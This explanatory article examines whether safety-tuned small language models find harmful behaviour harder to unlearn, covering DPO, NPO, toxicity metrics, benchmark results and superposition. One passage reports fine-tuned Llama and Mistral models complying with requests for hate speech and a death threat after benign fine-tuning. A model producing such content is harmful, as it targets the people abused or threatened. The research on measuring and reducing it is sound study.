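# Whether harmful behaviour is harder to unlearn in smaller safety-tuned language models

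## Safety tuning, toxicity and what "harder to unlearn" can mean

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first train a base model on very large collections of text, mostly from the web. They then train it further to answer requests and to avoid producing abuse, threats or dangerous instructions. Safety tuning is any later training meant to make the outputs less harmful, even if it also makes the model more useful. Developers usually release a family of models that share much of their training but differ in size, which is measured by the number of parameters, the trained numbers inside the model. A 7B model has seven billion parameters.

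*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of toxic output in 17 languages, compared safety-tuned models of different sizes and found small differences with no consistent direction. Among the possible explanations, the paper lists "challenges in unlearning harmful behavior (especially as model size decreases)". This is a conjecture, made in a single clause, about a pattern that was itself uncertain. It is also vague, because researchers use "unlearning" in two senses and a behaviour can be "harder" to unlearn in at least four ways.

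### Where the toxicity comes from

A base model learns toxic language the same way it learns everything else. At each position in a training text, the training procedure compares the model's predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. It does this whether the token is part of a slur or a recipe. A model that predicts abusive forum posts well must give high probability to abusive words after an abusive opening.

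*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much toxic text there is in the web collection used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 and in an open replica of that collection. It used Perspective API, a commercial classifier that gives a text a score from 0 to 1, roughly the probability that it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In the original collection, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more; in the replica, 2.1% did. Each collection holds about eight million documents, so these shares amount to roughly 340,000 and 170,000 toxic texts. The effect on output was large. When GPT-2 generated 25 continuations for each of a set of harmless sentence openings, 48% of the openings produced at least one toxic continuation. For toxic openings the figure was 88%.

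Gehman and colleagues tested how training data affects a model's toxicity by continuing GPT-2's training on non-toxic documents and, separately, on toxic ones. With no prompt, the original model had a 33% chance of producing something toxic in 25 attempts. This fell to 9% after training on the non-toxic documents and rose to 93% after training on the toxic ones. Yet the model trained on non-toxic documents still produced toxic text for 59% of toxic openings. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" its toxic training data, and suggested that toxic examples may be more salient to a model and so harder to unlearn. The 2024 conjecture added model size to this earlier concern.

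### What safety tuning does

Instruction tuning is the simplest kind of safety tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, often written by people, and continue next-token training on them. These examples include no bad answers, so harmful answers become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one and the good answers take up more of the total.

Preference tuning instead uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers. Next they have it produce pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a separate reward model to predict the choice. They usually assume that the probability of preferring one answer depends only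 on the difference between the two rewards. Finally they train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because the language model may otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers.

RLHF is expensive, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, points out that a poor reward model can greatly affect the result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes that model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution of the RLHF problem ties the reward of an answer to the probability that the tuned model gives it, so one can substitute the second for the first and train on the pairs directly. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

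$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$. That probability is $\pi_\theta$ under the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under a frozen copy from before training. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is tied to the frozen copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs.

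The DPO loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured as a ratio to its probability before training. Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal, the rejected one is a set of dangerous instructions, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal becomes twice as likely and the instructions a hundred times less likely, the loss falls to 0.46. It also falls to 0.46 if the refusal becomes half as likely and the instructions four hundred times less likely. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, and it doesn't specify what happens to answers outside the pair.

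A pair also changes the model more when the model still ranks the rejected answer too high, and less once the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

### Two senses of unlearning

In the strict sense, unlearning means making a model behave as if it had been trained without certain data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call these data the forget set and the remaining training data the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set achieves this by definition but is far too expensive, so practical methods try to approximate the result by adjusting the existing model. The strict sense grew out of privacy and copyright, where someone has a right to have particular records deleted.

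In the loose sense, a model has unlearned a harmful behaviour when it stops showing it. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, aim to stop harmful answers and say they are not trying to match a retrained model. Because they train only on bad examples, they count an irrelevant or nonsensical reply as a success. They report better alignment than RLHF with 2% of its computing time, but this comparison should be read with that generous standard in mind.

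Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, set a third standard that doesn't fit either sense neatly. They don't mention a retrained model, but they say the updated system should neither show nor *retain* the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.

The 2024 conjecture is about unlearning in the loose sense. It concerns chat models that went through preference tuning, and nobody was trying to reproduce a model that had never seen toxic text. This limits what one can infer from the technical literature on unlearning, much of which is about the strict sense. A small model that is bad at forgetting the biographies of particular authors may still be capable of learning to refuse.

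The mathematics of the two does overlap. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give the general objective of practical methods as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss lowers the probability of the unwanted text. The retain loss, weighted by $\lambda$, limits changes to the model's other behaviour, either by penalising drift from the original model on ordinary text or by continuing normal training on such text. The forget–retain trade-off is how much useful ability the model loses for a given amount of unwanted behaviour removed.

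### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

The most obvious forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Training normally descends the gradient of the prediction error; gradient ascent climbs it, so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This objective has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still produces an update about as large as before. The parameters therefore keep changing long after there is nothing left to remove, which damages the rest of what the model has learned. They call this catastrophic collapse.

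Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches of examples, the model still gave harmful answers, even though its loss on the harmful text had climbed above 60, high enough to suggest complete success. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model was also answering ordinary factual questions with nonsense.

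Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO with the preferred answer left out. Zhang and colleagues treat each text in the forget set as a rejected answer without a better partner, and obtain

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The added 1 makes the difference. As the unwanted text becomes unlikely, the ratio goes to zero and the loss settles at zero too, instead of falling without end. The NPO update is in fact the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight,

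$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which starts at 1 and fades as forgetting proceeds. With $\beta$ at 1, the weight is about 0.18 once a text is ten times less likely than it was, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is still 0.77 at that second point, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only with the logarithm of that number.

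They also tested both methods on a 7B chat model after teaching it the biographies of 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget a tenth of these, NPO with a retain loss was the only method whose result resembled the retrained model by their statistical test while largely preserving general ability. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, although one might expect the two to conflict. Forgetting suffered only at higher weights. Methods that train the model to reply "I don't know" tended to make it give this reply to common-sense questions too. Zhang and colleagues remark that this may be tolerable if one only wants to prevent undesirable content, but not if one wants to mimic a retrained model. All these results come from one model size, so they help explain how the methods work but can't show whether size affects unlearning.

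### Measuring toxicity

To say that unlearning has worked in the loose sense, one needs a measure of behaviour. The standard procedure is to give the model a set of prompts, draw several continuations of each, and have a classifier score every continuation from 0 to 1. Three summaries are in common use, and Jain and colleagues define all of them:

- Average toxicity (AT) is the mean score over all continuations, averaged over prompts.
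- Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages these worst scores.
- Empirical probability (EP), which other authors call toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above.

Take two invented prompts with three continuations each.

| | Scores | Mean | Worst | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |
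| Prompt B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| Model | | AT = 0.225 | EMT = 0.45 | EP = 0.5 |

If the single score of 0.60 were 0.49 instead, a difference few readers would notice, AT would drop slightly, to 0.207, and EMT to 0.395, but EP would fall from 0.5 to zero. EMT and EP also tend to rise with the number of continuations, because each one is another chance for a toxic output. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt and Jain and colleagues drew 10, so their EMT and EP figures can't be compared directly. AT doesn't have this problem with sample size, but it can hide occasional very toxic outputs from a model that is usually polite.

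None of the three is more reliable than the classifier it uses. Gehman and colleagues' hand judgements correlated with Perspective API scores at 0.83 for web documents but only 0.65 for text written by GPT-2. Such classifiers also overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention minorities. The company behind Perspective API retrains it from time to time, so Jain and colleagues advise rerunning evaluations rather than copying old scores.

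A low toxicity score can reflect short outputs rather than safer behaviour, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Jain and colleagues suspected this of the smallest model in one family, which had a low toxicity score but wrote continuations of about 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Detoxification can also shorten outputs. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which still reports toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity, found that GPT2-XL wrote less after the treatment and in some cases produced no text at all.

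Toxicity is also only one kind of harm. A polite recipe for a poison would score near zero for toxicity. For harm of that kind, researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a safety-tuned model answers instead of refusing.

### Four readings of "harder at small size"

The most immediate thing the conjecture could mean is that small models have more *residual harm*: after the same safety tuning, more harmful behaviour is left in a small model than in a large one. This is easy to measure, but the result can mislead because the two models may have started at different levels. A model whose average toxicity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 has changed more than one that goes from 0.20 to 0.15, but it is still more toxic. A more toxic base model is also not necessarily harder to detoxify. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025)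 trained 1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a growing share of posts from the forum 4chan. Up to a point, the models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic as base models, but less toxic than the others once the researchers steered their internal activations away from toxicity during generation. The researchers' explanation is that more examples gave the model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity, less entangled with other things. Any comparison of sizes should therefore report each model's toxicity before and after tuning. "The same tuning" is also ambiguous, since a learning rate that suits a 70B model may be a poor choice for a 1B model.

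On the *training effort* reading, we hold the target fixed, rather than the training recipe, and measure how much training each model needs to reach it. This amount is also called the alignment burden. The answer can depend on whether training is measured in steps or in computation. A step on a 10B model takes roughly ten times as much computation as a step on a 1B model, so the 1B model could need three times as many steps and still take much less computation to correct. The target also has to be based on what the model writes. In the OPT-1.3B experiment, a target based on training loss would have been met at 200 batches, about 800 too early.

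On the *lost ability* reading, "harder to unlearn" means that both models reach the target, but the small one ends up worse at everything else. This is the forget–retain trade-off at a fixed level of forgetting. The level must be fixed because a model that has barely changed will have kept its abilities.

Finally, two models may reach the same target with the same effort but differ in *relapse*, meaning how easily the harmful behaviour returns. Barez and colleagues review evidence that further training can quickly restore what unlearning had removed, sometimes even with a small amount of benign data unrelated to the topic. Relapse can be tested by training both models a little further on the same ordinary text and measuring toxicity again.

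These readings can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, a 1B and a 10B model both start at an average toxicity of 0.30, and the target is 0.10.

| Reading | Measurement | 1B model | 10B model | Harder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual harm | AT after 1,000 steps | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1B |
| Training effort | Steps needed to reach AT of 0.10 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 10B |
| Lost ability | Test accuracy before tuning and at the target | 40%, then 34% | 70%, then 68% | 1B |
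| Relapse | AT after later training on ordinary text | 0.14 | 0.22 | 10B |

These results are compatible. The large model improves quickly at first and then slows down, so it is ahead at 1,000 steps but reaches the target later. It loses little ability in the process, but its good behaviour is less durable. Someone who stopped the experiment at 1,000 steps would report that small models are harder to correct, while someone who waited for both models to reach the target would report the opposite.

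These readings can also be confused with one another. Suppose small models lose more ability per unit of toxicity removed, and their developers notice this and stop safety tuning early. The released small models will then be more toxic, and to anyone who tests only the finished models, it will look as if small models stay more toxic after the same tuning. A released chat model's toxicity depends partly on when its developer chose to stop, so comparing released models cannot by itself show whether the remaining toxicity was hard to remove, could be removed only with too much loss of ability, or was not a priority.

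## The 2024 benchmark that raised the hypothesis, and later toxicity measurements

Most earlier tests of toxic output were in English or used translations of English prompts, so Jain and colleagues collected new prompts. They scored more than 100 million web documents with Perspective API and kept 25,000 in each of 17 languages, drawn equally from four bands of toxicity. The first half of each document, about 400 tokens on average, is the prompt that the model has to continue. One of the two source collections had already been filtered to remove pages containing words from a list of obscenities, which left fewer than one toxic document in 10,000 for nine of the languages. The researchers therefore machine-translated toxic texts from other languages, and these translations make up 16.8% of the 425,000 prompts.

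Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language. Each model wrote ten continuations per prompt, of at most 512 tokens, so its score in each language is based on 50,000 continuations. Chat models received the prompt in their usual format with no instruction to continue it, so they could comment on the fragment or refuse. Many prompts are pornographic. When the researchers ran Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, over the English prompts, it flagged a third of them, 94% of these for sexual content. The benchmark therefore tests how a model continues web text, some of it very crude, rather than what it does when a user asks for abuse.

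### Base models

Across all the base models, size and toxicity hardly correlate (r = 0.015, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). With so many continuations, even a correlation this small is statistically significant. Jain and colleagues suspected that differences between families were hiding a trend within each family, so they turned to Pythia, a family of base models that differ in size but share training data and settings.

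| Pythia model | Average toxicity, English |
|---|---|
| 70M | 0.210 |
| 160M | 0.249 |
| 410M | 0.295 |
| 1B | 0.312 |
| 1.4B | 0.318 |
| 2.8B | 0.323 |
| 6.9B | 0.328 |
| 12B | 0.328 |

Toxicity rises with model size up to about 2.8B parameters, then levels off, with most of the increase below 1B. Jain and colleagues take this to mean that toxic language is a rare pattern in the training text, which only models above about a billion parameters capture well, much as larger models memorise better. Whatever the reason, a small base model starts safety tuning with less toxicity to remove. If small models were more toxic than large ones after safety tuning, the tuning would have had to reverse the original ranking.

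### Safety-tuned models

The safety-tuned models compared are Meta's Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2-DPO, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same Llama 2 base models. Both families include 7B, 13B and 70B models. The table gives average toxicity across German, English, Spanish and French, and lists Italian separately. The benchmark classes the first four as high-resource languages because plenty of text exists in them.

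| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, four languages | 0.271 | 0.298 | – |
| Llama 2-Chat, four languages | 0.093 | 0.076 | about 0.086 |
| Llama 2-Chat, Italian | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Tulu 2-DPO, four languages | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Tulu 2-DPO, Italian | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.116 |

(The 70B figure for Llama 2-Chat on the four languages follows from the model's Italian score and its overall score of 0.088.)

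Llama 2-Chat becomes less toxic from 7B to 13B and then more toxic at 70B. On the four languages, Tulu 2-DPO becomes more toxic from 7B to 13B and then less toxic at 70B. Its 7B model is the least toxic of the three, so the conjecture's premise that small safety-tuned models are more toxic does not hold for these languages. In Italian, the premise holds for the same three models, but their toxicity differs by at most 0.006.

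Jain and colleagues call these differences small on the basis of Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations. For Tulu 2-DPO on the four languages, the average is 0.106 at 70B and 0.096 at 7B, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.09. The gap of 0.010 divided by a typical spread of about 0.10 gives a d of 0.10. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random text from the 70B model would be more toxic than one from the 7B model 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Toxicity scores are more lopsided than a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide. Every pair that includes a 70B model has a d below 0.15, which corresponds to 54% at most. For comparison, the d between base models and preference-tuned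 models was 0.43.

That limit of 0.15 does not cover the pairs of 7B and 13B models. In Llama 2-Chat, the 7B model is more toxic than the 13B model, with a d of about 0.26 based on the appendix figures, the largest gap among the six models. In Tulu 2-DPO, the 13B model is more toxic, with a d of 0.11 by the same calculation.

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were sampled, since each four-language average covers 20,000 prompts. Training is a greater source of uncertainty, because each size is represented by one model from one training run, and nobody knows how much its score would change if the developer repeated the tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the share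 of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Their measure of harm and kind of training were different, but this variation is a reason not to read much into a single model per size.

Both families come from the same base models, which also allows a comparison of each model's toxicity before and after tuning, at least at 7B and 13B. Tuning reduced toxicity by 66% at 7B and 74% at 13B for Llama 2-Chat, and by 65% and 64% for Tulu 2-DPO. By this measure, Llama 2-Chat fits the conjecture, while Tulu 2-DPO shows practically no effect of size, even though its 7B model ended up less toxic than its 13B model.

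The benchmark's appendix also contains several comparisons that Jain and colleagues leave out of their discussion of size, and they point in different directions:

- Tulu 2 before DPO, with instruction tuning only, scored 0.087 at 7B and 0.135 at 13B. This is a d of about 0.40, larger than any gap in the main comparison, and the larger model is the more toxic one. DPO then brought the 13B model down to 0.108, while the 7B model rose slightly to 0.096.
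- Swallow, a Japanese family built on Llama 2, became steadily less toxic with size after instruction tuning: 0.159 at 7B, 0.153 at 13B and 0.145 at 70B. Its expected maximum toxicity and its share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell in the same order.
- StableLM 2, with 1.6B parameters, went from 0.303 as a base model to 0.173 after DPO. Mistral 7B went from 0.273 to 0.220 in Zephyr, a version that its developers also tuned with DPO. The small model lost far more toxicity, although the two differ in much besides size.

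The Tulu 2 7B results also show that the conclusion can depend on the summary statistic. The model's average toxicity rose during DPO, but the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 12.0% to 9.5%, which someone concerned about the occasional very abusive reply would consider an improvement.

Preference tuning did not always lower toxicity. Three versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, each tuned with a different preference method, scored about 0.30, and a set of preference-tuned 7B and 13B Llama models scored between 0.27 and 0.29, compared with an average of 0.281 for base models. Within each set, the choice of method made almost no difference (d below 0.1).

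### Three explanations that nobody tested

Jain and colleagues conclude that there is "no conclusive answer" on whether size affects toxicity in safety-tuned models. They then suggest three things that could explain the mixed results:

- "lack of hyperparameter tuning" for the smaller models. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, and the best values can differ between sizes.
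- "reward models trained toward generations by larger models". If large models wrote the answers that a reward model learned from, it may judge a small model's answers poorly and so train the small model towards the wrong things.
- "challenges in unlearning harmful behavior (especially as model size decreases)", which is the conjecture itself.

They tested none of the three. They scored models that other people had trained, and a test would require training new ones. For instance, researchers could tune several sizes on the same data, find the best settings for each size separately, and check whether the small models still came out worse. They leave this to future work.

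The paper's own results cast some doubt on its three suggested explanations. DPO has no separate reward model, so the reward-model explanation can apply to Tulu 2-DPO only in a modified form, in which larger models wrote the preference data. Poor hyperparameters could raise or lower a model's toxicity, so that explanation is compatible with nearly any pattern. The unlearning explanation leads to a more definite prediction, which fits Llama 2-Chat between 7B and 13B and Swallow throughout, but not Tulu 2-DPO on the four languages. Because all three explanations concern something going wrong in small models, none of them accounts for the rise in Llama 2-Chat's toxicity between 13B and 70B.

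The smallest model in the main comparison has seven billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the smallest Pythia model and well above the size at which Pythia's toxicity levels off. If small models do have trouble unlearning harmful behaviour, it could appear only far below 7B, where this comparison has no data.

### How far to trust the scores

The benchmark includes safety-relevant scores for smaller models in BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual instruction-tuned models. On high-resource languages, the 560M version scored 0.142 and the 7.1B version 0.182, where lower is better. Jain and colleagues doubted the 560M version's low score because its continuations were very short and, they suspected, of poor quality.

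The problem is different for well-tuned models, which write so little toxic text that their average toxicity mostly measures something else. Only 0.7% of prompts led the 7B Llama 2-Chat model to produce a continuation scoring 0.5 or more, compared with 0.5% for the 13B model. Even if every continuation of those prompts had scored 1, they would have added only 0.007 to the 7B model's average. More than half of the 0.017 gap between the two models' averages must therefore come from text that scores below 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity.

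Differences among such low scores are hard to interpret. A drop in average toxicity from 0.09 to 0.08, for example, has no agreed meaning. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the classifier. They point out that its scores do not correspond to how severe a text is, how common such texts are or how many readers would object. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API and partly funded the 2024 benchmark, scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text.

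One of the benchmark's prompts is a diary entry about a bad day, full of swearing. The 70B Tulu 2-DPO model continued it in the same tone, complaining about having to attend a wedding. Perspective API gave the continuation a toxicity score of 0.93, while Llama Guard gave it less than 0.01, presumably because the writer threatens nobody. The two classifiers agree fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.78 on English text. Refusals can also get high toxicity scores. Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for the meanest possible remark about Asian students. In one run it rebuked the user for being xenophobic, and Perspective API scored the rebuke at 0.548, above the threshold for toxic text.

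According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations in the benchmark averaged slightly more than that, and 512 tokens of English can run to about 2,000 characters. If the limit applied in 2024, any abuse after the first 501 characters of a continuation was not scored.

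Errors that depend on language should matter less when comparing model sizes, because every size gets the same prompts, but they don't cancel entirely. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and studies in which German text scored as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. If the small model in a family answered German prompts in English more often than the large one, its score would change for reasons unrelated to how abusive its answers were.

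Retraining the classifier can change results substantially. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests. Jigsaw didn't publish version numbers that would let researchers tell which classifier had produced an old score. Retraining may have little effect on comparisons within the 2024 benchmark, provided Jain and colleagues scored all the models at about the same time, but it makes comparisons between their scores and later ones unreliable.

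Such comparisons will soon be impossible to repeat with the same classifier. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of its toxicity-scoring service and offers no help with moving to another tool. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) still used the service to score reasoning models on 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but researchers can't use these to measure the toxicity of a new model's output. To extend the 2024 comparison after December, they will have to score both the old and new continuations with a different classifier.

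### Measurements since 2024

No later study appears to have examined the three explanations directly or run the benchmark's prompts on several sizes of a newly tuned model family. More recent toxicity measurements provide only indirect evidence on the question.

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) report evidence against the idea that smaller models are more toxic. They gave four released chat models prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements whose toxicity is mostly implied. They scored the responses with Perspective API and measured the share that scored above 0.5. They then tried to detoxify each model with DPO, using three sets of paired toxic and non-toxic texts. People did the rewriting for ParaDetox, ChatGPT generated DetoxLLM, and each model rewrote its own toxic outputs for the third set.

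| Toxic share of responses | Before | After ParaDetox | After DetoxLLM | After own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

The 3B model started the least toxic and improved the most with every set. This is close to the opposite of what the conjecture predicts, at least on the *residual harm* reading. However, the models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size, and the smallest has three billion parameters. The starting figures also depend on the prompts. In another test in the same paper, the untreated 3B model produced toxic responses 26.8% of the time instead of 33.7%, a difference of 6.9 points, which is larger than the gap between the 3B model and either of the Llama 8B models.

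Models of about the same size can differ by much more than this. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven released models on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had almost identical toxicity probabilities, at 98.8% and 99.5%. After instruction tuning by their developers, the probability fell to 62.8% for Llama but only to 79.3% for Mistral. The two models differ by 16.5 points but only roughly a billion parameters, so it is risky to attribute a difference between models from different developers to size.

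Fraser and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but they studied the relapse of safety-tuned models rather than their initial toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on an existing version of Dolly, a general instruction dataset, that omits safety-related questions. They then asked both models for hate speech and scored the toxicity of the answers that were not refusals. Mistral's answers became more toxic on average and more variable. The toxicity of Llama's answers changed less, although it also complied with more unsafe requests than before. The smaller change in toxicity may be partly because the 1B model is worse at writing abuse. When asked for a death threat, it wrote a repetitive text about a raven that scored 0.571, while Mistral's threat scored 0.911. On this prompt, the smaller model looks safer by toxicity score but no different by refusal count, because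 both models complied.

Broader safety tests are less favourable to small models, but their results also conflict. *aiXamine* (2026) compared sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, where the models share an architecture and a tuning procedure. It found that safety scores rose almost linearly with size up to about 4B, and interpreted this as a sign that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles. This is the closest recent result to the 2024 conjecture, and it covers the size range that the Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2-DPO comparison left out. However, the scores cover many kinds of safety, so the rise could come from tasks that have little to do with toxic language. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) measured attack success rates and found no general correlation with size, though larger models did worse in the Qwen and Llama families.

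## The view that small models lack the capacity to unlearn cleanly

The aiXamine comparison ended by suggesting that small models may lack capacity, but did not specify what the capacity is for. One possible answer, from research on how neural networks store what they learn, is that a small network may have to pack harmful and useful features so tightly that training against the harmful ones damages the useful ones. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this for toxic language across several model sizes. However, there is some evidence for the separate steps of the argument, and it supports the 2024 conjecture better than the toxicity scores of released models do.

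### How features come to share directions

At each layer, a network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. Many researchers think that a feature of the text, such as being in French or containing an insult, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If a network had at least as many dimensions as features, it could keep all the directions at right angles, and training could change one feature without affecting the others. Li and colleagues argue that language models almost always have more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

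The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, written $\rho$. It is 0 at right angles, 1 when the directions coincide and −1 when they are opposite. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring the sign, because an edit along a shared axis affects both features even if they point opposite ways. When a network stores $N$ features in $M$ dimensions and $N$ is larger than $M$, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

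$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}}$$

For 12 features in four dimensions, this is 0.43. With very many features, it approaches $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the width. That is 0.032 for a width of 1,000 and 0.016 for a width of 4,000. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds the same relation for typical overlaps in a toy model, so a network four times as wide has about half the overlap.

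In theory, this connects size with interference. If overlap is a main source of a network's errors, the toy model predicts that the width-dependent part of the error is inversely proportional to width. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that real language models come close to this, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 against a predicted 1. It adds that the supporting measurements come from the last layer, which converts vectors into token probabilities, and don't show what causes errors in the rest of the network.

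*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes how overlap affects unlearning for people and other named entities. When two entities share a direction, an update that changes what the model has stored about one unintentionally shifts the other as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-dimensional network represents a useful feature A as the vector (1, 0) and a harmful feature B as another vector of length 1. To remove B completely, we subtract from every vector its component along B. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that A then keeps $1-\rho^2$ of its squared length, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between A and B. The loss on A, measured as the squared distance between the old vector and the new one, is therefore $\rho^2$.

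| | Small overlap | Large overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of B | (0.1, 0.995) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Overlap $\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A after removing B | (0.99, −0.10) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Squared length left | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Loss on A | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The overlap is six times as large in the second case, and the loss is 36 times as large.

Typical overlaps in a language model are much smaller than either of these. At a width of 1,000, the average squared overlap is about 0.001, so removing one direction erases about 0.1% of the average feature. At a width of 4,000, it erases a quarter of that. Neither loss would be noticeable on a test. The mechanism can matter in practice only if toxic features overlap with some useful features far more than average, or if safety tuning removes many directions at once.

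Toxic features might overlap more than average because toxic text is rare in filtered web data. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources that together contained 12 features, and they varied how much one source contributed. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As it became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8, which was well above the minimum possible, 0.43. By analogy, a model trained on filtered web data may have a poorly separated representation of toxic text.

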